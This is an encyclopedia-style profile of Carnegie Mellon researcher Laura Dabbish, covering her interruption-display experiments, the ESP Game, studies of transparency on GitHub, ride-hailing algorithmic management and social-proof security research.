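# Laura Dabbish: Career and Research at Carnegie Mellon University

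## Doctoral training, early collaborators and first faculty post, 2001–2008

Laura Dabbish is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, jointly appointed in the Human-Computer Interaction Institute (HCII) and Heinz College. Dabbish studies how people work together through software, especially how they behave when it lets them see what others are doing. In a profile on Seoul National University's website, Dabbish describes the subject as "the social effects of digital transparency". Examples of this transparency include feeds of friends' activity, traces of re-used content and visualizations of how a team interacts.

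The work belongs to human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. Much of it falls within computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the part of HCI that studies how people work together through computers. The main CSCW conference has the same name. The HCII is a department of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. Heinz College, still called the Heinz School in 2008, is the university's college of information systems and public policy.

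Dabbish trained at the HCII and finished a doctoral thesis there in 2006, *Coordinating initiation and response in computer-mediated communication*. Computer-mediated communication is any exchange through a computer, such as email or instant messaging. A National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship helped fund the research. Dabbish's main co-author in these years was Robert Kraut, a social psychologist with a 1973 doctorate from Yale. Kraut had spent 12 years as a research scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories and Bell Communications Research, according to EDUCAUSE's *Robert Kraut*. His discipline clearly shaped the experiments they ran together, which used team jerseys and questionnaires about group identity alongside the software.

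### The interruption experiments

When one worker interrupts another to ask for help, the person asking usually benefits more than the person answering. In a shared office, a worker can glance through the door to see whether a colleague is busy before interrupting, but colleagues in different cities cannot. From the early 1990s, researchers tried to solve this problem with awareness displays, which show on screen how busy a distant colleague is. Some showed live video of the colleague's whole office.

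Dabbish and Kraut (2008), in *Awareness Displays and Social Motivation for Coordinating Communication*, observed that researchers had almost no evidence that awareness displays improved the timing of interruptions. They argued that people interrupt at bad times either because they don't know a colleague is busy or because they know and don't much care, and that a display can only help with the first problem. They cited an earlier study of IBM employees who took a display's signal that a co-worker was extremely busy as a sign that it was a good time to interrupt.

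To test both causes, Dabbish and Kraut built a game for two people in separate rooms. One player, the asker, had four minutes to identify a picture hidden under small black squares. The squares disappeared gradually, while larger pieces of the picture appeared at random places and then vanished, so an asker who looked away could miss a clue. The other player, the helper, played Jumpers, a video game that the researcher Daniel McFarlane had used in earlier studies of interruption. In Jumpers, people leap from a building and the player moves a stretcher to catch them. From zero to nine jumpers could be in the air at once.

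The helper could also see the uncovered picture, so they knew what the asker needed to know. The asker could send 20 yes-or-no questions about it. Each question covered the helper's game until the helper answered, and jumpers could fall to the ground in the meantime.

Dabbish and Kraut then varied what the asker could see of the helper's workload. The full display showed a live copy of the helper's screen in a small window. The abstract display showed only icons, one for each jumper. In the control condition, the asker had no display. Every asker played one round of four pictures under each condition, in a balanced order.

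They also varied the rewards, this time between pairs. Some askers wore the same colour jersey as the helper, earned a reward based on the pair's average score, and competed alongside the helper against other teams for a fifty-dollar prize. Others wore a different colour, earned a reward based only on their own score, and competed against the helper for the prize. All helpers believed they were on a team with the asker, so any effect of the rewards on the helpers' scores had to come from what the askers did.

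In *Coordinating Communication*, Dabbish and Kraut (2003) ran the game with 36 pairs. Either display reduced the chance that an asker would send a question while jumpers were on the helper's screen from 75% to a little over 40%. Helpers saved 71% of their jumpers when the asker had no display and about 75% when the asker had one. The type of display made no reliable difference.

The display did affect the askers' speed, though not their accuracy. They took 121 seconds on average to identify a picture with the full display, 105 with the abstract one and 110 with none. The slowdown only just reached statistical significance. In a longer account of the same experiment, *Awareness Displays and Interruption in Teams*, Dabbish and Kraut offered two explanations for it. Watching a second game may have divided the askers' attention. Or the askers may have "overtimed" their questions by waiting for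 the perfect moment, such as a jumper at the top of a bounce, when going by a rough count of jumpers would have served the helper just as well. Still, 64% of the askers ranked the full display as their favourite.

### Why the 2003 and 2004 results differ

In 2003, askers with joint rewards sent about a third fewer questions per minute than those with separate rewards. But they timed those questions no better, and their helpers saved no more jumpers. Dabbish and Kraut concluded that people were motivated to use the display whether or not they shared a reward. They suggested that it may be enough to make an interrupter aware of the other person's constraints.

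They had doubts about this reading from the start. The players in each pair were students of similar age who had met before the game, and that alone might have made the supposedly independent askers considerate. It was hard to imagine telemarketers being as considerate with information about who was at dinner.

A year later, in *Controlling Interruptions*, Dabbish and Kraut reported that askers used the display to time their interruptions only when they shared a reward with the helper. This appears to contradict the 2003 finding. The researchers used the same game but changed the conditions around it, and those changes explain much of the difference.

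The most important change was probably time pressure. In 2003 the askers were rewarded only for correct answers, so they could wait for a quiet moment without losing any reward, whatever they thought of the helper. In 2004 they were also rewarded for speed. Each question now also stayed on the helper's screen for at least five seconds, which made the helper lose one jumper on average. Interruptions in the 2003 game were typically shorter, and the helper often lost none.

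Dabbish and Kraut also did more to make askers with joint rewards feel part of a team. These askers saw a photograph of their partner in the team jersey and chatted with them by computer about majors, weekends and favourite restaurants. The chat partner was actually a confederate who sent answers given by earlier participants. Askers with separate rewards saw a picture of someone else, answered the same questions on a web form, and now competed against other askers instead of the helper.

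Scores on a group identity questionnaire support the idea that the 2003 version of the team was too weak. That year, askers with joint rewards scored 5.07 on identification with their partner and other askers scored 4.67, a difference that was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. In 2004 the scores were 4.24 and 3.75, and the difference was significant. In their 2008 article, Dabbish and Kraut concluded that the 2003 attempt to create teams had failed, and they declined to draw any conclusion from it about motivation. The 2003 claim that rewards made no difference is best read with the knowledge that the experiment had not produced two groups that felt very differently about their partners.

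In the 2004 experiment, 33 pairs sent 1,480 questions in total. The figures below are the averages Dabbish and Kraut reported for that experiment in 2008.

| Measure | Asker's reward | No display | Abstract display | Full display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpers on screen when a question arrived | Joint | 1.95 | 1.60 | 1.69 |
| Jumpers on screen when a question arrived | Separate | 1.98 | 1.93 | 2.02 |
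| Jumpers saved by the helper | Joint | 53.2% | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Jumpers saved by the helper | Separate | 50.3% | 53.2% | 54.4% |

With joint rewards, askers who had a display sent their questions at quieter moments, and the helpers performed better as a result. The display hardly changed the timing when rewards were separate. This difference was the main result, but it was not apparent from the questionnaires completed afterwards, in which 69% of askers with joint rewards and 64% of those with separate rewards said they had used the full display to time their questions.

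Information also mattered. Some askers who had joint rewards but no display said they asked fewer questions, or none, because they could not tell what the helper was doing. They wanted to be considerate, and the only way they could do so was to go without help.

Dabbish and Kraut changed several things at once in the 2004 experiment, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from each of money, solidarity and time pressure. The interpretation that best fits both experiments is that people will wait for a good moment when waiting has no disadvantage, but need some stake in the other person when it seems to have one. Askers with separate rewards could in fact have waited, since they finished their pictures no faster than the others.

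### How much should a display show?

Dabbish and Kraut recommended the abstract display because they argued that it helps the person being interrupted as much as the full display does and distracts the interrupter less. The evidence that both displays help the interrupted person equally is good for 2003 and somewhat weaker for 2004, when helpers on joint rewards saved a few more jumpers with the full display, though not reliably more.

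The evidence on distraction is mixed. The display slowed askers in 2003 but had no effect on how fast they identified the pictures in 2004. Dabbish and Kraut believed that the new reward for speed had left too little variation in completion times to reveal a difference, so they turned to eye-tracking. In the 21 pairs with usable recordings, askers directed 20% of their fixations (the brief pauses of the eye on one spot) at the full display and 15.6% at the abstract one, and looked correspondingly less at the picture they had to identify. Each fixation on the picture also lasted about a third longer, which the researchers took as a sign that askers found it harder to process.

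For the 2008 article they used recordings from 19 pairs. Most of the extra looking in those recordings came from askers with separate rewards, who were not using the display to time their questions. This looking used up attention without helping anyone, which is a reasonable argument for showing less when the viewer's motives are uncertain. But that argument is based on where people looked, and only the 2003 experiment showed that a full display made anyone worse at the task.

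A helper's workload is harder to measure in an office than in the game, where it was the number of jumpers in the air. Dabbish and Kraut thought that software might estimate it from sensors, and noted that other researchers had already used sensors available on a laptop to predict with over 82% accuracy whether managers and programmers were interruptible. For strangers, who have no team to care about, they suggested charging for interruptions, with a price that rises as the recipient gets busier. A price would also reveal little about what the recipient is doing. They acknowledged that these ideas were preliminary. In the laboratory, every question was equally important and mistakes harmed only cartoon figures, and nobody had yet put a display built on these principles into a workplace.

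Email shows the recipient's side of the problem, the "response" in the title of Dabbish's thesis, because a message can wait and the recipient has to decide whether to answer it at all. In a 2005 study, Dabbish and colleagues asked people whether they had replied to an email and examined how their answers related to the message's perceived importance and their social relationship with the sender. A 2006 study examined the strain that email puts on people at work.

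### The ESP Game

Dabbish's other notable collaboration as a doctoral student was with Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon. Computers at the time could not reliably tell what a photograph showed, so they proposed getting people to label pictures by playing a game for fun, the ESP Game. Like her other project, it involved two people at separate screens who could barely communicate. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004) argued that good labels would make image search more accurate, give visually impaired people descriptions of what was on a website and help users block images they did not want to see.

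According to Science News, the game randomly paired players who had logged on and showed each pair the same image. The partners could not talk to each other. Each typed words that described the image, and as soon as they had a word in common, both earned points and moved on to the next image. A round lasted 150 seconds and had up to 15 images.

Some images came with "taboo" words that neither player could use. Suppose a pair sees a dog on a beach, and "dog" is taboo. One player types "sand", "ball" and then "sea", while the other types "puppy" and then "sea". They match on "sea", a label the picture probably would not have received if both players could have typed "dog". According to *Games with a Purpose* (von Ahn, 2006), a match earned more points the more taboo words an image had, and players could pass on an image they found too hard.

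The method works because the two strangers share almost nothing except the image. To score points, a player has to guess what the other would type, and the best guess is usually something in the picture. No expert needs to check the answers, because two people who cannot confer will usually agree only on labels that fit the image.

Von Ahn and Dabbish estimated that if people played the game as much as popular online games, it could label most images on the Web in a few months. In a talk at Google in the summer of 2006, von Ahn said that 5,000 simultaneous players would label Google's whole image index in two months. Google adopted the game soon afterwards, as Techdirt's *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help* (2006) reported. Techdirt and Science News both credited the game to von Ahn alone, although Dabbish was also an author of the 2004 paper. The Techdirt article also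 noted that the players were doing useful work unpaid, many without realising it.

A weakness of the scoring was that players who wanted to agree with a stranger would choose safe words. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic pointed out in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that a language model can often deduce such words from the labels an image already has, so a new match adds little information. For example, if a picture is already labelled "beach" and "sand", a match on "sea" adds little. Taboo words discourage safe choices, but they only rule out particular words, so players can still use the next most obvious one. The criticism concerns how informative the labels were and does not dispute that they were correct.

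In 2008 von Ahn and Dabbish generalised the design of the ESP Game. A "game with a purpose", as they defined it, has people complete a task that is easy for them but impossible for computers, and they do it because they enjoy the game, not for pay or out of goodwill. The ESP Game is an output-agreement game, in which two players receive the same input and must produce the same output. In an input-agreement game, players describe their inputs, such as pieces of music, and decide from the descriptions whether they have the same one. In an inversion-problem game, one player gives clues and the other uses them to work out the answer. Time limits, points and high-score lists help to keep people playing.

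As a way of labelling pictures the ESP Game now belongs to history, since AI models can describe most photographs directly.

### The Heinz School

By June 2008 Dabbish's affiliation had changed from the HCII to the H. John Heinz III School of Public Policy and Management, also at Carnegie Mellon. The combined report of the two interruption experiments in *Information Systems Research* lists her Heinz School affiliation. The journal received the manuscript in November 2004, and it went through three revisions.

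Dabbish and Kraut wrote the article for readers who study how organizations use information technology, and they criticized that field's best-known theories. These could predict that people would adopt a tool they found useful and easy to use, but did not help designers make one. Dabbish and Kraut proposed starting from the conflict of interest between the people a tool connects. For interruptions, that meant considering both what a display should show and how a firm pays its staff. They cited an earlier study of software engineers who interrupted one another so often that the group missed its deadlines. The firm had rewarded each engineer for individual performance, so a better display would probably have changed very little.

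## Studies of work made visible online, 2009–2015

In the interruption experiments, one person could see a little of one other person's work. Around 2010, Dabbish turned to websites where thousands of people could watch one another work and look up what anyone had done months before. She continued to study interruptions for a while, and her dblp publication list, *Laura A. Dabbish*, includes studies from 2009 and 2011 of people who interrupt themselves at the computer. But her main project over the next few years was a set of studies of GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together.

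Dabbish's main collaborator on these studies was James Herbsleb, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon. He had trained in law and psychology before taking a master's degree in computer science in 1991, and worked at Bell Laboratories from 1996 to 2002. Much of his earlier research concerned the delays that arise when programmers on one project work far apart. Their first paper together, in 2010, was about coordination in a lunar robotics project.

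### Why GitHub suited the question

Most projects in the GitHub studies were open source, meaning that anyone may read and reuse the code. GitHub records each change to the code as a "commit". A programmer without permission to change a project can make a personal copy, called a fork, and change that. The programmer can then propose adding the changes to the original by sending a pull request, which the project's maintainers can discuss, accept or reject.

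All of this leaves activity traces, the visible record of a person's past actions on the site. Users can "follow" a person or "watch" a project, and a feed then shows them each new action. A diagram called the network view shows the commits across every fork of a project.

Earlier research on awareness had mostly studied small, well-defined teams, and most of the software it tested showed only the latest activity. Sites such as Facebook had many users and long histories of activity, but people did little of their work there. GitHub combined a large number of users, a long history of activity and the work itself. In early 2011 it held over a million code repositories and had 340,000 registered contributors, most of whom had no employer or manager in common.

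### What users read in the traces

For *Social Coding in GitHub* (2012), Dabbish, Stuart and colleagues interviewed 24 GitHub users for 45 minutes to an hour each. Thirteen were heavy users, with more than 80 people watching at least one of their projects, and 11 were peripheral users. Nine were hobbyists and 15 used the site for work. The researchers asked each user to go back through their last session on GitHub and explain how they interpreted the information on the screen. They then sorted the answers by what the user had seen, what the user had concluded from it and what the user was trying to do.

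The users relied on four kinds of cue:

| What users saw | What they inferred | What some of them did |
|---|---|---|
| How recent and how frequent someone's commits were | Interest and commitment | Gave a prolific newcomer permission to change the code directly |
| The order of someone's actions | What the person was trying to achieve | Asked for a useful change that its author had not yet offered |
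| How many people were watching, following or commenting | Importance to the community | Took a closer look at the project or person |
| The details of a change, such as which files it touched | Relevance to their own work | Joined the discussion before the change could break their code |

One project owner noticed from the activity in a fork that somebody was trying to run the project with the newest development version of Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Without waiting for a bug report, the owner inferred that users wanted the two to work together, and recalled thinking, "I don't know if it works with Rails master so let me check".

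Traces were less useful when a decision depended on something nobody had written down. Owners often had a plan for their project, which they called their vision, and a stranger could not see it in the code. One owner could tell that a submitted change would cause serious problems later, and had to write back to explain why it wouldn't work. Owners also sometimes needed several rounds of comments to understand what the author of a submission was trying to do. Dabbish and colleagues concluded that people communicated mainly when they could not find what they needed in the traces.

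Users also changed their behaviour because others could see it. One user compared writing code for a large audience to being on stage with a "Hollywood smile". Another made changes less often, and a third felt free to experiment only in a niche project that nobody watched. Some owners did not want to reject code from long-standing contributors in public. In a review also titled *Social Coding in GitHub*, Aranda (2012) considered this growing caution one of the more interesting findings, but warned that regular users of the site would find few surprises in the paper. Their familiarity with the findings is mildly reassuring, since the study aimed to describe what regular users do.

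The interviews are good evidence of what people noticed and how they reasoned, but weaker evidence that the reasoning was right. The abstract describes the users' strategies as "effective", but the researchers did not check whether heavily watched projects were better or whether prolific newcomers were trustworthy. The interviews also give a reason for doubt, because several users treated the number of watchers as a sign of quality, while some people watched a friend's project just to promote it.

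### Kinds of transparency

At the same conference, Stuart, Dabbish and colleagues offered a general vocabulary for such sites in *Social transparency in networked information exchange* (2012). They divided social transparency into three dimensions. Identity transparency shows who people are, and content transparency shows what they have done to a piece of work, including its earlier versions. Interaction transparency lets third parties see how other people deal with each other.

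The distinction is useful because a site can have one kind of transparency without the others. A document with a full editing history but anonymous editors has content transparency but no identity transparency. GitHub had a good deal of all three, and each had benefits and drawbacks. Names and profiles made people accountable for their code, but also let project owners judge contributors on more than their code. The history of changes let users learn from skilled programmers, but discouraged some of them from experimenting. Public discussion of a pull request let outsiders object if the change would harm their own projects, but made rejecting the change more awkward.

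Dabbish, Tsay and colleagues (2014), in *Transparency and Coordination in Peer Production*, weighed the benefits and risks of transparency for peer production, in which people choose their own tasks without a boss or a market to allocate them. The main benefit they found was "pre-coordination", which is what people do to prevent a conflict before they have any reason to talk. Programmers watched the projects their own code relied on, wrote their changes so that strangers could follow them, and alerted other projects to important decisions. In one example from the 2012 interviews, the engineers at a popular website all used an interviewee's project and watched for changes to it, because a faulty release could stop their work for a day.

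Dabbish and colleagues took the dangers they listed mostly from earlier research. People may have more information than they can attend to. They may misread an action that was not meant for them, especially without its context. Workers also sometimes need to hide in order to experiment or find faster ways to work. The GitHub interviews provided some support for this last point. Misreading is harder to study by interview because people who have misread an action usually don't know it.

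### Judging strangers and their code

Owners of popular projects regularly receive code from strangers. In *Impression Formation in Online Peer Production* (2013), Marlow, Dabbish and Herbsleb asked how owners form impressions of these contributors and whether those impressions affect what happens to the code. Jennifer Marlow, then at the HCII, was the first author.

They interviewed 18 GitHub users, 17 of them men, and looked for people who owned a project with at least six authorised editors, because such projects tend to receive more pull requests. Sixteen were professional developers or consultants and two were doctoral students. The interviewees thought aloud as they looked at the profiles of two or three other users, some of whom they knew well. They also brought up pull requests they had recently accepted or rejected and explained each decision. Discussing real cases made their accounts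 more dependable than general recollections, though they were still explaining their choices after the fact.

Owners consulted profiles selectively, when they were exploring projects, about to deal with someone, or wondering whether a newcomer might be valuable later. They judged expertise from a person's activity across projects and gave particular weight to successful work with well-known ones. These impressions affected how receptive owners were to a stranger's code.

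In *Social Media in Transparent Work Environments* (2013), Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb used signalling theory to explain why an owner with many requests would use such a shortcut. The theory concerns how people judge a quality they can't observe from something they can. An owner can't see whether a stranger will still be around to fix bugs next year, but can see whether the stranger has maintained other projects, and uses that record to decide how much attention and effort to give.

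Five of the 24 people in the first GitHub study said that profiles now served as portfolios and influenced hiring at many companies. Marlow and Dabbish examined this in another 2013 paper, *Activity traces and signals in software developer recruitment and hiring*. Calefato (2024), writing about GitHub's achievement badges, cited its findings that the site's design strongly influenced which traces employers could use and that employers favoured reliable traces that took little effort to find and assess.

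Those two preferences can conflict. An employer can read a follower count at a glance but learns little from it about whether someone writes good code. Reading the code is much more informative, but it takes far longer and requires expertise. In an independent study of websites that combine developers' profiles, *Mutual Assessment in the Social Programmer Ecosystem*, Singer, Figueira Filho and colleagues found that some recruiters had trouble interpreting what they saw. Hiring based on such traces may therefore work best when a programmer evaluates them.

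Interviews could not show how often any of this changed an outcome, so Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb used GitHub's own records in *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub* (2014). They analysed pull requests statistically to find which technical and social measures were associated with acceptance. They started from the common belief that open source is a meritocracy, in which only the technical quality of a contribution counts.

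Pull requests were more likely to be accepted when they followed good technical practice, such as including tests, and when the submitter had a stronger social connection to the project manager. Those that drew many comments were much less likely to be accepted, and the size of that effect depended on the submitter's earlier dealings with the project. Well-established projects were more conservative about what they accepted.

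The social result has at least two explanations. Managers may favour people they know, which would count against the meritocratic view. Or people who know the manager may send more suitable code because they have learned about plans that strangers cannot see. The 2012 interviews support both, since owners objected to changes that clashed with their plans and were also reluctant to offend long-time contributors. Repository data cover far more requests than interviews could and record what happened to each one, but they don't record the manager's reasons or whether the manager looked at the submitter's profile. Researchers would need to show managers the same code under different names to separate the two explanations.

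Acceptance of a pull request is also a rough measure of its success. In *Let's Talk About It* (2014), Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb studied extended discussions of pull requests and found that a project's core team sometimes rejected a contribution and then solved the same problem another way. The submitter then got the feature even though the pull request was recorded as rejected.

### When a trace misleads

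In all of the GitHub research, the traces had some connection with the quality people were trying to judge; a record of past code, for example, is at least relevant to whether someone can program. Nguyen, Dabbish and Kiesler (2015), in *The Perverse Effects of Social Transparency on Online Advice Taking*, examined what effect a trace has when the advice that comes with it is not very good. Sara Kiesler had co-authored the transparency framework.

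The experiment varied whether people who received advice could also see a history of the adviser's activity. Those who saw the history were more likely to take mediocre advice because it increased credibility. In a talk later that year, *Transparency in open collaboration environments*, Dabbish (2015) said the "mere presence" of an activity history was enough to have this effect. The result was perverse because people generally expect more information about an adviser to help them tell good advice from bad.

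Dabbish also led a project on investment decisions. Carnegie Mellon University's *Financial Advice Taking in Online Environments* describes preliminary work in which irrelevant information about financial advisers' online activities made the advisers more credible and led to poor investment choices. Researchers who design automated advice have also noted the finding. *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?* (2020) cited the effect of activity transparency on the adoption of mediocre advice as a known problem in recommender systems.

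Because the researchers decided who saw the history, they could attribute a difference between the groups to the history itself rather than to the kind of adviser who has one. The GitHub studies could not separate the two. The researchers also knew how good the advice was, which is rarely possible with a real pull request. However, the situation was simplified, since people judged an adviser they had never dealt with and would not meet again.

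The result weakens the GitHub interviews as evidence that programmers can judge a stranger from an activity history, but does not refute them. The programmers who said they could may have been right, since they were experts looking at relevant work and could read the code themselves. But they would probably have felt just as confident if the history had been uninformative. The risk of being misled is greatest for someone who can't check the work directly, such as a recruiter who does not program or an investor choosing between funds.

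In the same talk, Dabbish cited two further studies from 2015, one with Marlow and one with Marlow and Jodi Forlizzi, as evidence that the way a site presents someone's activity affects how competent that person seems. A designer who chooses which actions to display therefore also influences who seems competent.

It was unclear how far these findings applied inside companies. *Open source-style collaborative development practices in commercial projects using GitHub* (2015) noted that most of the evidence about GitHub came from open source, although a growing number of commercial projects were using the site. Most open source contributors can leave a project if they dislike the scrutiny, and they can inspect the maintainers' records as easily as the maintainers can inspect theirs.

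Microtask marketplaces, where people do small online jobs for pay, lacked that balance. Dabbish described them as having monitoring and surveillance but little transparency about how the platform assigns and evaluates work. Workers had few signs of who else was there or what others were doing. Between 2012 and 2014, Dabbish, Kiesler, Marlow and Peter Kinnaird, another member of the framework team, published a series of short studies on showing workers the workflow their task belonged to, their co-workers or the person who had requested the job.

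## Algorithmic management and computer security, 2014–2019

Dabbish and Min Kyung Lee, a researcher at the HCII, studied ride-hailing drivers, who were in much the same position as the microtask workers. Lee had earlier studied how office staff responded to a robot.

In *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) gave the name "algorithmic management" to software that takes over a manager's functions and the company rules that support it. The rules matter as much as the software because the company decides what happens to drivers when a program's count shows that they often turn down work.

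Uber and Lyft were then the largest ride-hailing companies. Drivers used their own cars and, as independent contractors, chose their own hours. Software matched them with passengers, showed them where fares were high and scored their performance, so a few managers in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers they rarely dealt with.

The researchers interviewed 21 drivers in 13 American cities. Eleven of the drivers worked for both companies. The researchers checked the drivers' accounts against interviews with 12 passengers, 128 posts from drivers' online forums, and 132 company blog posts and other official materials. Four drivers had also driven taxis, trucks or private cars for a living, and the researchers asked them to compare the two kinds of work.

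### One ride request

When a passenger requested a ride in 2014, the software picked a driver and showed them the passenger's name, photograph, rating and location. Uber gave the driver 15 seconds to accept. The app had no button for declining, so a driver who didn't want the ride had to let the time run out. One driver complained that the map was zoomed in so far that anyone unfamiliar with the area could hardly tell in time whether they wanted to go there.

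Drivers could not see why the software had chosen them for a ride. Uber said that the closest driver got the request, but the researchers learned that other factors could count, including the driver's and passenger's ratings and how long the driver had been logged in. Drivers could see one another's cars on the map, so they sometimes noticed that the software had passed over several closer cars. One driver, who was over ten minutes away while three cars were apparently right beside the passenger, attributed the request to a GPS error and rejected it. Another did not mind having driven as far as 17 miles to pick up a passenger, because so few drivers were out that they really were the closest.

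Letting a request expire lowered a driver's acceptance rate, the share of requests the driver accepted. The companies sometimes guaranteed hourly pay to drivers above a certain rate, and could review or deactivate those whose rate was too low.

The calculation did not account for why a driver refused a request. Female drivers avoided picking up men without a photograph at night, and a glitch sometimes delivered a request with only a few seconds left to accept it. Both counted against the driver. Some drivers emailed the company to explain, but often got no reply.

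After the ride, driver and passenger rated each other out of five stars. Drivers were proud of an average like 4.98 and worried about losing the work if theirs fell below 4.7. Many thought the rating was a poor measure of their driving, because passengers who were drunk, late for a flight, or annoyed by traffic or a high fare might mark them down. They also suspected that people rated them like restaurants, which rarely get a perfect score. Most of the passengers, however, said they were more lenient with drivers than with other things they reviewed online.

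New drivers worried most about their ratings because a single bad one lowered their average more. An established driver's average covered a hundred rides or more, so getting one star instead of five lowered it by at most 0.04. The same bad rating lowered the average of a driver with 38 rides by about 0.1. One experienced driver had stopped worrying about a 4.85 after deciding that the ratings contained a lot of error. Lee and colleagues also saw a drawback in such stable averages, since drivers safely above the cut-off had little reason to improve.

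### Workarounds and surge pricing

Drivers who knew more about the software could use it to their advantage. One had learned that Lyft sent requests from farther away the longer a driver waited, and switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests. Lyft did not publish this, and drivers who didn't know it either accepted the distant requests or lowered their acceptance rate by refusing them. During promotions that paid by the hour, drivers who wanted a break parked among other drivers' cars so that requests would go to someone else.

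The forums worked well for sharing advice about ratings. When a driver with a 4.63 average asked for help, about 50 comments arrived within two hours. Questions about how the software assigned rides mostly drew sympathy and jokes, because nobody there knew the answer. Company representatives occasionally replied, but other posts soon buried their replies.

"Surge pricing" raised fares where demand exceeded supply, and the app coloured those areas on a map to attract drivers. More than half of the drivers interviewed ignored it. A surge could end before they arrived, and drivers inside the area were not guaranteed a request from it. Some thought the higher fares were unfair to passengers, and some drove mainly for the social contact. One driver, who had lived in the city for 35 years, ignored the map. Surge pricing brought drivers out in some cities where it applied citywide, which suggests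 that a large part of the problem was how quickly surges changed and their restriction to certain areas.

### What Lee and colleagues recommended

The researchers mainly recommended that the app explain its assignments or let drivers ask about them. They expected drivers to refuse fewer distant rides if they no longer mistook those assignments for errors. This is plausible, but it is based on a handful of drivers' accounts, and the researchers did not test an explanation on anyone. An explanation could also lead drivers to accept rides that still weren't worth taking, since extra information made people more willing to follow mediocre advice in the experiment by Nguyen, Dabbish and Kiesler.

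Lee and colleagues acknowledged that full disclosure had drawbacks. The companies might regard the method as a trade secret, and drivers who knew it could game it, as the driver at the traffic lights already did. This might benefit drivers but make passengers wait longer.

They also advised designers of surge pricing to consider how fast people can move, their motives other than money, and their feelings about fairness. They warned against judging workers by numbers alone, questioned using a five-star scale that people associate with products, and proposed forums where drivers could build on one another's knowledge. They left open how software could make exceptions for a good reason, as human managers routinely do.

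The researchers were surprised that few drivers wanted more control over their assignments. They thought drivers might accept the lack of control because they could choose their hours, or because most had never known anything else. One driver who also drove a taxi preferred the taxi dispatch system, which showed all the waiting requests and let drivers choose among them.

Another possible explanation is that 19 of the 21 drivers worked part time, and none had done the job for more than about a year. Drivers who could stop whenever they liked had less reason to resent the software than those who depended on driving for their income. Company policy also prevented the researchers from interviewing the developers, so what they knew about the software came from official statements and drivers' guesses.

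### Ride-hailing since then

Drivers in 2014 wanted to know why they got particular rides, but they could at least work out their pay, because they kept a constant 80% of the fare, even during surge pricing. Uber later began using software to set pay for each trip, so drivers now also have to wonder why a ride pays what it does. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers in the United Kingdom from before and after the change. They found that pay fell, Uber's cut rose, and both pay and the allocation of jobs became less predictable.

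Later research suggests that the workarounds also serve the company. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling*, Lindsey Cameron, who studies ride-hailing drivers, says that small choices such as switching the app off and on or declining several rides in a row give drivers a sense of control, which keeps them online. Cameron calls this a "good bad job", one that people find attractive despite its insecurity. On this view, the satisfaction that surprised Lee and colleagues was real but is poor evidence that the arrangement was fair.

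### Decisions at a distance

Ride-hailing companies made decisions about people they never met. *Making Decisions From a Distance* (Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish, 2015) examined whether distance itself changes such decisions when a human makes them. Participants gave medical advice to a stranger either across a table or by video. The researchers suspected that video would weaken advisers' sense of the stranger's feelings but not their grasp of the facts and probabilities, so that advisers would take more risks on the stranger's behalf and care less about the stranger's pain.

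The same young woman, a confederate, played the stranger every time and described two problems. In one, she could add a drug to her allergy treatment, with an 85% chance of gaining two symptom-free years and a 15% chance of losing two. In the other, she had to choose between a painless treatment, which left a 20–25% chance of her condition returning, and a very painful one, which left almost no chance of that. The researchers counted recommending the drug as risky and recommending the painful treatment as dehumanising.

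Video made no overall difference to either decision. The researchers found a difference only when they divided the advisers by "self-construal", meaning whether people define themselves more through their relationships (interdependent) or through their own qualities and achievements (independent).

| Advisers | Recommended the risky drug, in person | By video | Recommended the painful treatment, in person | By video |
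|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependent | 66% | 100% | 44% | 91% |
| Independent | 66% | 47% | 91% | 84% |

The two differences were statistically significant only among the interdependent advisers, who also reported feeling less emotion for the woman by video than in person. Advisers on video reported putting more effort into the problem than those in the room, so the interdependent advisers did not seem to be trying less hard by video.

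This is weak evidence for a general effect. The researchers recruited 74 people but dropped 28 who were suspicious of the confederate or failed an attention check, leaving about a dozen in each of the four groups. The labels are also debatable, because the "risky" drug offered an average gain of 1.4 years and an adviser might recommend the painful treatment out of concern for the woman's long-term health. Questionnaires meant to detect dehumanisation showed no difference between video and face-to-face advice. Lee and colleagues called for larger studies, and for studies of experts, whose training might protect them.

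### Security as a social matter

Dabbish's security research began with the question of why people ignore tools that would protect them, even free ones. As late as 2018, fewer than 10% of Google account holders had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, according to *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)*, a 2022 review by Das, Faklaris and colleagues.

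One possible reason is that people don't understand the technology. Kang, Dabbish, Fruchter and Kiesler (2015), in *My Data Just Goes Everywhere*, asked people to draw and explain how the internet works. Participants without a computing background drew simpler pictures that left out many of the organisations and layers involved. People who drew more detailed pictures saw more threats to their privacy, but the researchers found no direct relationship between technical background and what people did to protect themselves. Teaching everyone how networks work would therefore probably not be enough.

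Dabbish's main collaborators on the alternative, social explanation were Jason Hong, a computer scientist at the HCII, and their doctoral student Sauvik Das. In Futurum's *Using Psychology to Increase Online Security*, Hong traces the idea to an overheard conversation in which someone mentioned a friend who had slipped on ice and broken a laptop, and the listener immediately went to back up their own data.

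Facebook gave them the chance to test this on a large scale when it was about to advertise its optional security settings with a general message. *Increasing Security Sensitivity With Social Proof* (Das, Kramer and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 50,000 people saw one of eight announcements. Seven used "social proof", the tendency to treat other people's behaviour as a guide to one's own, with wording like "108 of your friends use extra security settings". The eighth did not mention friends. The announcements promoted three features: Login Notifications, which warn of a new login; Login Approvals, a form of two-factor authentication; and Trusted Contacts, which lets friends help a user who is locked out.

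Simply giving the number of friends worked best, leading 37% more viewers to explore the features than the non-social announcement did. More people adopted the features as a result, but those who explored them after a social message were no more likely to adopt them than those who did so after the non-social one.

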